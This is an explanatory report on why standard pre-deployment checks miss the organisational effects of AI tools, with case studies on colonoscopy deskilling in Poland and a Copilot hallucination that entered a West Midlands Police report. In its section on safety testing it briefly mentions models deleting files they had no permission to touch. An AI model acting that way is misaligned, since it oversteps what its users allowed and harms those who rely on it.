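# Unintended consequences of adopting AI in organisations, and why standard safety checks miss them

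## What organisations check before they deploy an AI tool

Hospitals, police forces, government departments and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for ordinary work such as reading medical images, drafting reports, sorting job applications, writing software and answering customers. Practice varies widely, but before deploying a tool, most organisations use some mix of four standard checks: model safety testing, accuracy validation, compliance review and human oversight. A tool can pass all four and still leave the organisation, or the people it serves, worse off, because people, teams and incentives change in response to the tool once it is in use.

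Harm of that kind is an unintended consequence, meaning an outcome of adopting the tool that nobody involved aimed for. The idea goes back to the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose 1936 paper traced the "unanticipated consequences" of purposeful action to ignorance and error, among other causes. An unintended consequence can still be anticipated, as when a manager foresees that staff will get careless and goes ahead anyway, without wanting them to. Unintended consequences can also be good, but the ones discussed here are harmful.

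### The four checks

The first check is model safety testing, which the developer of the underlying AI model does before release, sometimes with outside testers. They give the model prompts or tasks, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and count how often it does something it should not, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting files it had no permission to touch. Developers often publish the results, which are mostly rates, in a system card or model card. An organisation that buys a tool built on the model seldom repeats these tests, and instead reads the card or trusts that someone else has. The testers usually cannot know whether the model will be used in a call centre or a cancer ward, so they have no particular workplace to test it in.

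Accuracy validation checks a sample of the tool's outputs against known answers. The vendor does this before the sale, and a careful buyer repeats it in a pilot. The result is one percentage or a pair of them. For a tool that detects a disease, the pair is sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Bias audits of hiring tools are similar, but compare results across groups of applicants. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to record any margin of error that might make their use of personal data unfair. Where a tool supplements or replaces human judgement, it also advises them to document how they might compare human and algorithmic accuracy side by side. This advice is sensible, but it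 omits the joint accuracy of people working with the tool, which is how the organisation will mostly use it after the rollout. The separate accuracy figures for people and the tool do not predict their joint accuracy.

In a compliance review, lawyers, data protection officers and procurement staff compare a written description of the planned use with the law and internal policy. The best-known European example is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires and which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 35(1), in the wording that the ICO reproduces, requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to carry out the assessment "prior to the processing". The ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* guidance divides the work into seven steps: deciding whether an assessment is needed,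 describing the processing, consulting the people affected, considering whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, identifying the risks, finding ways to reduce them, and recording the conclusions in a signed document. The organisation scores each risk for likelihood and severity. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

For human oversight, a manager decides before the rollout that somebody must review the tool's output or be able to override it, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. The check is whether there is a reviewer with enough training and the authority to refuse. It usually produces a line in a policy and, later, a record of approvals. That line can matter a great deal in law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a restriction on decisions about people that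 involve no meaningful human part, so having a real reviewer can determine whether the restriction applies at all. But requiring a review does not measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

### How the result can get worse while the tool stays the same

Reviewers change over time, and researchers described two of these changes long before the current tools existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit computers named it in the 1990s. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to step in when the machine fails, which requires the skills the operator no longer practises.

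Managers face the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people gain something by raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the original version in 1975, about British monetary policy. If a manager rewards staff for the number of documents they clear in an hour, for example, the number may go up and no longer be a good sign that anybody read them.

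An invented example shows how little has to change. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 documents and makes an error in 4% of them, so that 40 contain a mistake. In the pilot, reviewers read every document and catch 75% of the errors. They fix 30, and 10 get through. The organisation is content with that and rolls the tool out. The reviewers now have other work to do, the tool has looked reliable so far, and they read one document in five. Those 200 documents contain about 8 errors, the reviewers catch 6, and 34 get through. As a formula:

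errors that get through = documents × error rate × (1 − share read × share caught)

The result is 10 in the pilot (1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 1 × 0.75)) and 34 after the rollout (1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.75)).

The tool is still 96% accurate, as it was in the pilot, so a second accuracy validation would find no change. The model still gives the same answers to the safety testers' prompts. The compliance file still describes a process with human review, and a reviewer still has the authority to refuse. To get back to 10 errors while reading only a fifth of the documents, the organisation would need a tool with an error rate of about 1.2%.

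The calculation assumes that reviewers pick documents at random and catch errors as reliably as they did in the pilot. If they can tell which documents look risky and read those, fewer errors get through. If automation bias sets in and they catch only half of the errors in the documents they read, the figure rises from 34 to 36. The tool may still be an improvement. If staff used to leave 50 uncorrected errors per 1,000 documents when working by hand, 34 is better, though the gain is much smaller than the pilot results suggested. Finding this out requires someone to examine finished documents. This is part of post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring outcomes once a tool is in use, beyond checking that it runs correctly.

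### Whether existing rules would catch the problem

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, mentions automation bias by name. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to supply it in a form that lets human overseers understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that this clause divides responsibility unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They argue that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The invented example supports their point about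 context, because the reviewers' workload cut their reading to a fifth, and a provider cannot see that.

Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* text. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer in the example might notice that reviewers were reading less if the logs happened to record which documents they opened. But unless the provider's instructions call for it, the article does not plainly oblige anyone to count the errors that reviewers missed.

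None of these high-risk duties applies yet, as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.

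The same regulation's rule for older systems matters more here than the delay. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If reviewers go from reading everything to reading a fifth, the design has not changed, so this does not by itself bring an older system under the Act.

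Employers in the EU already have a duty to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the July regulation softened it, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Transparency duties also apply, including the labelling of deepfakes, and DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* covers them. These duties have little to do with how well a reviewer reads.

Another AI Act duty, which also takes effect in December 2027, comes closer to catching the change in the example. The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if the risks materialise. If the deployer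 considers that any of this has changed, it must update the information. A drop from reading every document to reading one in five would presumably qualify, provided somebody noticed it. But the duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, so an ordinary company that sorts job applications with AI does not have to do the assessment.

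The DPIA requirement, by contrast, is already in force, and its stated scope is broad. The ICO describes its focus as the potential for harm "to individuals or to society at large". In its AI guidance, the ICO also calls on organisations to keep the DPIA as a "live" document and review it regularly, partly because people may "adjust their behaviour over time in response to the processing itself". This is close to the problem this report describes, but the guidance mainly considers the people whose data the tool handles, and a reviewer who has stopped reading does not obviously belong to that group.

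Employers' written assessments are narrower still. When the ICO examined the use of automated tools in recruitment, it found some good assessments, with clear risks and safeguards. But most of those described in its *DPIAs* chapter concentrated on the tool the employer had bought and included little about which hiring decisions it would feed. Many employers had left the risk section unfinished or had identified no risks. In one case, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the whole document. Another employer rated the remaining risk "very high", did nothing to reduce it and did not consult the regulator. The ICO uses words like "most" and "many" instead of counts, and its findings cover only recruitment, so they are better evidence of how a DPIA can fail than of how often it does.

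The usual reference in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also states explicitly that risks can arise from how people use a system, who operates it and the social setting, which is roughly the claim at issue here. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI goes further by listing "human-AI configuration" among its 12 risks, according to an unsigned summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. An organisation that followed all of this conscientiously might well catch the 34 errors, but the framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it.

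The people who designed the standard checks did give some thought to wider effects. It is less clear whether anyone has to measure those effects once a tool is in use. Opinions also differ on how much the checks miss. According to a UK government toolkit, existing approaches cannot handle these risks.

The nine cases below were chosen because each is documented by a study, an official record or detailed reporting. They also involve different mechanisms, from doctors' skills to programmers' usage targets, since nine versions of one failure would reveal little about the checks in general. Some are included even though the harm, or the tool's part in it, is disputed, because leaving them out would keep only the cases that support the argument. Cases chosen this way can show how a check misses something, but not how often that happens.

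## Colonoscopy in Poland: doctors' detection rates without AI after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then draws it slowly back while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents it. Doctors miss some because a fold of the bowel hides them or because nobody notices them on the screen. Computer-aided detection (CADe) is an AI tool meant to help doctors notice the polyps that are visible on the screen. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether the box contains anything worth removing.

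The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If they are right, a tool that mainly adds very small adenomas to the count could raise the rate without preventing many cancers.

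The evidence for the tool comes from randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the tool and 36.7% without it. In the British COLO-DETECT trial, doctors using one such tool also found more adenomas per examination (The Hospitalist, 2025). These trials compared detection with the tool switched on to detection in a control group without it. Results in ordinary practice have been more mixed. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a device for three months, saw no significant difference and did not keep it. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way in 2025, because the evidence on cancer cases and deaths was very uncertain.

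### The fall in unaided detection

In November and December 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an Olympus computer-aided detection (CADe) system as part of ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Under the trial's design, the AI processor came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing colonoscopies without AI after they had started working with it.

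Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this to compare unaided examinations from roughly three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The main comparison covers 1,443 examinations, and a supplementary analysis adds those done with AI:

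| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were about 31% lower than before AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, and only four doctors' rates rose.

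How much this harmed patients is less clear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before, 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. So the adenomas that doctors stopped finding may mostly have been less dangerous, but there were too few advanced lesions to rule out a substantial fall in those as well.

### Why a trial of the tool would not show this

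If the Polish researchers had run an ordinary trial starting when the tool arrived, they would have compared the detection rate with AI (25.3%) to the rate without it (22.4%). They would have reported that AI raised detection by 2.9 points or, more cautiously, that the difference could be due to chance. Only the earlier rate of 28.4% shows that both rates were lower than before the tool arrived.

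If using the tool makes doctors worse at working without it, the control group in a trial performs worse, and the tool looks better by comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit in published trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the control group's doctors in each trial had been using AI.

The other standard checks would also have missed this drop. As with the drafting tool, the software had not changed and a person was still in charge, in this case a highly experienced doctor. The drop was found because the centres had recorded detection rates before AI and, during a trial, repeatedly switched the tool off. A hospital that leaves the tool on permanently has no unaided examinations from which to measure such a drop.

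### Whether the tool caused the fall

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the tool arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors had just stopped doing screening ones, so their total workload may have risen much less than the study's count.

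A change in the patients seems the more serious problem. Those examined without AI in the second period had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. More of them were men, which should have pushed the rate up. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and Zhou thinks some uncorrected difference between the groups is likely. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. If doctors were hurrying in the second period, that could have lowered detection regardless of AI.

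The detection rate with the tool on also does not fit neatly with a simple deskilling explanation. If AI adds about eight percentage points, as in the trials, and doctors get worse only when it is off, detection with AI should have been well above the earlier period's 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Something else, such as the new mix of patients, may have lowered detection in all examinations that winter. Or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the tool was on or off, with the tool making up part of the loss. The data cannot separate these explanations, and after adjustment the difference between AI-assisted examinations and the earlier period was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02).

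Chance affects the pooled result less than the results for individual doctors. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia quoted in The Hospitalist, said that his detection rate might vary by 8% or more at random in such a small dataset. That is a good reason to ignore the individual results, since each doctor did fewer than 100 of these examinations on average. The true fall in the pooled rate could still be as small as 1.6 percentage points. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that does not easily explain why the average for all four centres fell.

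Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and asks whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. This may well be the better description, and it is close to Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation. They suppose that doctors who rely on the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. In one experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a polyp detector was running. In another, doctors reading mammograms found less when they expected computer support. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the box, they could still have known how to search, but their patients would have been no better off than if the doctors had lost the skill.

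The journal printed letters about the study in December 2025. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can leave some of the spotting to a machine may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills needed when the machine is absent or wrong. Such a shift is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

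In August, Budzyń and Romańczyk told reporters that the size and consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their later, more careful reply to the letters, written with their colleague Yuichi Mori, they describe the work as hypothesis-generating and say clinical studies are needed to determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Studies that found no loss

A Japanese study found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed CADe in half of its examination rooms. They used propensity score matching, which pairs patients with similar characteristics, to compare 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. In unaided examinations, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, and those who had started lower stayed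 about the same.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

Henry and East also noticed that, in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. They make a similar claim about high-grade adenomas, but the difference there is small, with raw counts of 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers attribute the gap in cancers to small numbers and to differences between the patients that the matching had not removed. The cancers averaged about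 2 cm across, and it is hard to see how a box around a small polyp would make a doctor overlook one. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer.

The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not depend on laboratory results. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the experienced doctors, the shares were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After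 adjustment, neither group's share in the last phase differed significantly from its share in the first.

For the experienced doctors, who most closely match the Polish ones, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two teams counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may wear off once the tool is gone. It may also matter that the tool had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

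A separate worry is that trainees may never learn to search properly, though the little evidence available is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and had only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The clinical case that AI erodes doctors' skills therefore depends on a single before-and-after comparison, and results from Japan and Norway contradict it.

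### An experiment on effort

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested for a similar effect with a design that avoids most of the Polish study's problems. Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 1,222 people recruited online to work with or without an AI assistant. In the first, the AI group solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

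This first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group again skipped more, but this time the difference could have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave 76% against 89%, with a clear difference in skipping. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the worse performance.

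These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, which makes it less implausible that behaviour could change in the Polish study's three months. The skipping suggests that people did worse partly because they were less willing to try. But the control group had also just practised fractions more, which would help it on the test, and an endoscopist who has done 2,000 colonoscopies does not lack practice in that way. The participants also had little at stake, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The experiment makes the Polish explanation more believable without showing that it is correct. It is also relevant to programmers who rely on AI, discussed later.

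### Whether it matters if the tool stays on

One could argue that doctors' performance without the tool doesn't matter if the tool is always available. Allan Tucker, another academic quoted by the Science Media Centre, summarises one side of the debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Bhuta similarly argues that people have given up countless small skills to machines and have mostly benefited.

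Some rough arithmetic shows what this depends on. If p is the share of examinations done with the tool off, then:

change in detection rate = (1 − p) × gain with the tool on − p × loss with the tool off

If AI adds 8 points to the detection rate, as in the trials, and doctors without it lose 6, as in Poland, a hospital's overall rate is higher than before AI as long as the tool is off in fewer than 57% of examinations. An occasional outage then makes little difference. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the trials' control groups had already lost skill through using AI. If the control groups had lost 6 points, the real gain over the old standard is only 2 points, and the break-even share drops to 25%. The Polish figures alone show no gain to offset the loss, since detection with the tool on was below the earlier rate. Arguing that lost skill does not matter therefore requires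 a reliable figure for the gain over doctors' performance before AI, which a trial provides only if its control group has not been affected.

The tool is also unavailable or switched off more often than a buyer might expect. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyber-attacks and failed IT systems. A more ordinary reason is that a hospital drops the device after a trial, as Zhou's did. Doctors also switch it off themselves. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using the tool, partly because of its false alarms, while those early in their careers relied on it most. If that pattern is general, the doctors who choose to work without AI are mostly those who depended on it least. A young doctor who moves to a hospital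 without the tool would be more of a concern.

A doctor who has stopped searching is a problem even when the tool is on, because it can only mark what the camera shows. The doctor still has to clean the bowel wall, look behind the folds and notice growths that the software misses. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, warn in their letter on the Polish study that AI does little to help detect serrated polyps, another kind that can lead to cancer. They worry that doctors will look for the software's markings instead of polyps.

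van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off. This would have picked up the Polish drop, whatever caused it. It also means withholding the tool from some patients, which is uncomfortable if the tool works, although their letter allows for doing the practice in simulation. A simulator could show whether a doctor can still find polyps unaided, but perhaps not how hard the same doctor looks on an ordinary working day.

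## West Midlands Police: a false AI search result in an official report

The Polish researchers knew which colonoscopies doctors had done with AI, but the chief constable of West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, did not know that a member of staff had put a question to an AI tool in September 2025. He found out four months later. By then the tool's false answer had appeared in an official report, and he had told Parliament that the force did not use AI.

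The report was about a football match that Aston Villa were due to play against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests over the war in Gaza. In England, the local council issues a stadium's safety certificate and can take advice from a safety advisory group that includes the police. Birmingham's group advised that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The prime minister called this "the wrong decision", and several inquiries followed.

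The fullest account is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. Cooke drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and on recordings of the group's meetings. He called his views preliminary.

### How the false match reached the report

On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the result to the "silver" commander, who writes the tactical plan for an operation, and the commander noted it in the plan. On 17 September the manager also told the "gold" group, which sets the strategy, about the result at its first meeting. This account comes from Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from the chief constable, Craig Guildford.

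Seven weeks after the search, the silver commander wrote a report for the advisory group's meeting on 24 October. It said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. A member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the line was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. According to Cooke, the report had approval "from the most senior level of the force".

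The line passed through several stages of human oversight (a commander, a planning meeting and the force's leadership) before it reached an outside body, and apparently nobody looked up the match. Unlike the recruiters in the hiring experiments discussed later, the senior officers did not know they were reading AI output. They were trusting a colleague, so automation bias does not describe their mistake very well.

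The force's categories may have made the mistake easier to make. In the Home Affairs Committee's hearing transcript, *Football Policing* (2026), Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson distinguished "intelligence", which somebody has assessed, from "information", which can be anything that helps a commander decide. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara added that national guidance recommends online research. A web search about an old fixture would presumably count as information, and few people would think it needed formal assessment.

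Officers had already checked the national system where police football units share reports on past matches, and it held nothing on Maccabi playing in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained to MPs that the club had played there without any recorded incidents. One of the MPs, Paul Kohler, asked why the force had not accepted that as the answer. That answer was useful because the police wanted to know whether the fans had caused trouble. Staff instead kept searching for a match, and Copilot gave them a false result.

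### The ban came first

The advisory group had already advised excluding the football fans on 16 October, before the written report containing the AI hallucination existed. It is therefore too simple to say that the hallucination got the fans banned, although the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) wrote in August 2026 that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision".

The force had at first planned to admit them. On 1 October Wilkinson held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which saw serious disorder. The force changed its mind after that meeting and after reading official Dutch reports. Officers briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October and again on 16 October, when the group confirmed its advice. Cooke found the silver commander's first briefing materially accurate, and the second did not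 contain the errors that later appeared in writing. The chair asked for the written report only after these briefings, amid public criticism, for what he called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The IOPC's wording is defensible if it refers to that second consideration, but it doesn't explain why the police wanted the ban. The fictitious match had been in the silver commander's plan since September, when the force still intended to let the fans in, and a past fixture with no mention of violence is hardly a reason to exclude anyone.

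Cooke's list of inaccuracies in the written report makes the AI error look smaller still:

| Claim in the written report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham | No such match; an interviewee traced the claim to Copilot |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match over several days | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
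| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
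| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Every error about Amsterdam makes the disorder look worse or puts more of the blame on Maccabi's supporters. Random errors would probably have included a few that went the other way. Cooke attributes the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and he found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. He also found that some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no role in preparing the report. These gaps explain the West Ham line less well than the other errors, because an intelligence manager produced it and briefed colleagues on it.

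MPs later attributed more to the AI than Cooke had. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. According to the committee, a letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October already included information from an AI search. If this is right, Cooke's figure of one AI error in eight is too low, and AI material reached the chair six days before the group confirmed its advice.

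The committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this. At least one figure in the letter, that 2,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, matches the force's own record of what the Dutch had told it. The chair had asked for the letter to get a "slightly more clear rationale" for a preference the police had already expressed. AI may therefore have strengthened the case for the ban, but there is little sign that the police got the idea from it.

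### What Copilot added to a weak process

The force also lost track of its sources without AI. Wilkinson took handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch commanders, turned them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The meeting mattered far more to the decision than the West Ham match did, since Roberts called it the "tipping point".

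*The Sunday Times* could still ask the Dutch police about the conversation, however. They did not recognise the parts of the written report that the newspaper put to them, and its article of 23 November was one of the first public signs that something was wrong. An AI search has no second participant who can object to how others later describe it. Colleagues have only the answer unless the person who ran the search keeps a record or speaks up.

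The answer also looked more reliable than it was. It included a date, an opponent and a competition, as a fixture list would, while an officer who half remembered a match would probably have written something vaguer. This is a guess about how the commanders read the line, since neither Cooke nor the committee asked them to explain it in these terms. The same guess would apply to the claims about Amsterdam if some of those came from Copilot. An officer who already expected the fans to be violent would have had little reason to question an answer that fitted that expectation. The committee has not published the query, so outsiders cannot tell whether its wording made such an answer more likely.

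### Why the chief constable denied using AI

On 1 December, MPs first asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He said the reference to it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. When he appeared before the committee again on 6 January, he said "We do not use AI" and that one person had done a Google search. O'Hara, appearing with him, also said that AI had not been used.

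According to Guildford's letter, he learned about Copilot three days later, on 9 January. He wrote to the committee to correct his evidence on 12 January, two days before Cooke's letter came out.

Part of the explanation is that there were two searches. The force's dedicated football officer had used Google, and the intelligence manager had separately used Copilot. Anyone who asked where the match came from could get an honest answer about the Google search and ask no further. Guildford describes the result passing through an email, a plan and a meeting, but does not mention anyone noting which tool had produced it. When the committee's chair asked whether the officer had used "the AI function on Google", Guildford could only repeat that he had been told it was a Google search. It was a good question, because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, and even the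 person searching may not think of that as using AI.

A record of the tool would have made the right answer easy to find, but Guildford could also have asked the intelligence manager. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, but found that people inside the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January and that somebody should have told him. It also criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", given that MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

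The committee also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, though it is unclear what this means in practice. In late January the acting chief constable, Scott Green, said the force had stopped using Copilot "until further notice", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. The force had evidently been using it to some extent before then. Perhaps staff could open the program but had no permission to use it for this kind of research.

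The standard checks had little to assess, since there is no indication that anyone had planned to research old fixtures with Copilot. On the day of Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that making sure police AI is "always accurate" was a legitimate concern, as Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records. A more accurate tool might well have avoided this error, but a force cannot check the accuracy of AI-generated statements if it does not know which of its statements came from AI.

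### The inquiries so far

In the same debate, Mahmood said she had no confidence in Guildford, and he retired later that month. Green declared the affair a critical incident on his first day in charge, a step Cooke thought the force should have taken much earlier. Green also promised staff "bespoke training".

Cooke had planned to visit six other forces and to brief the Home Secretary again before he left office at the end of March. In May the Home Office's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* page still contained only the January letter. The Home Affairs Committee published the government's response to the committee's own findings on 29 April.

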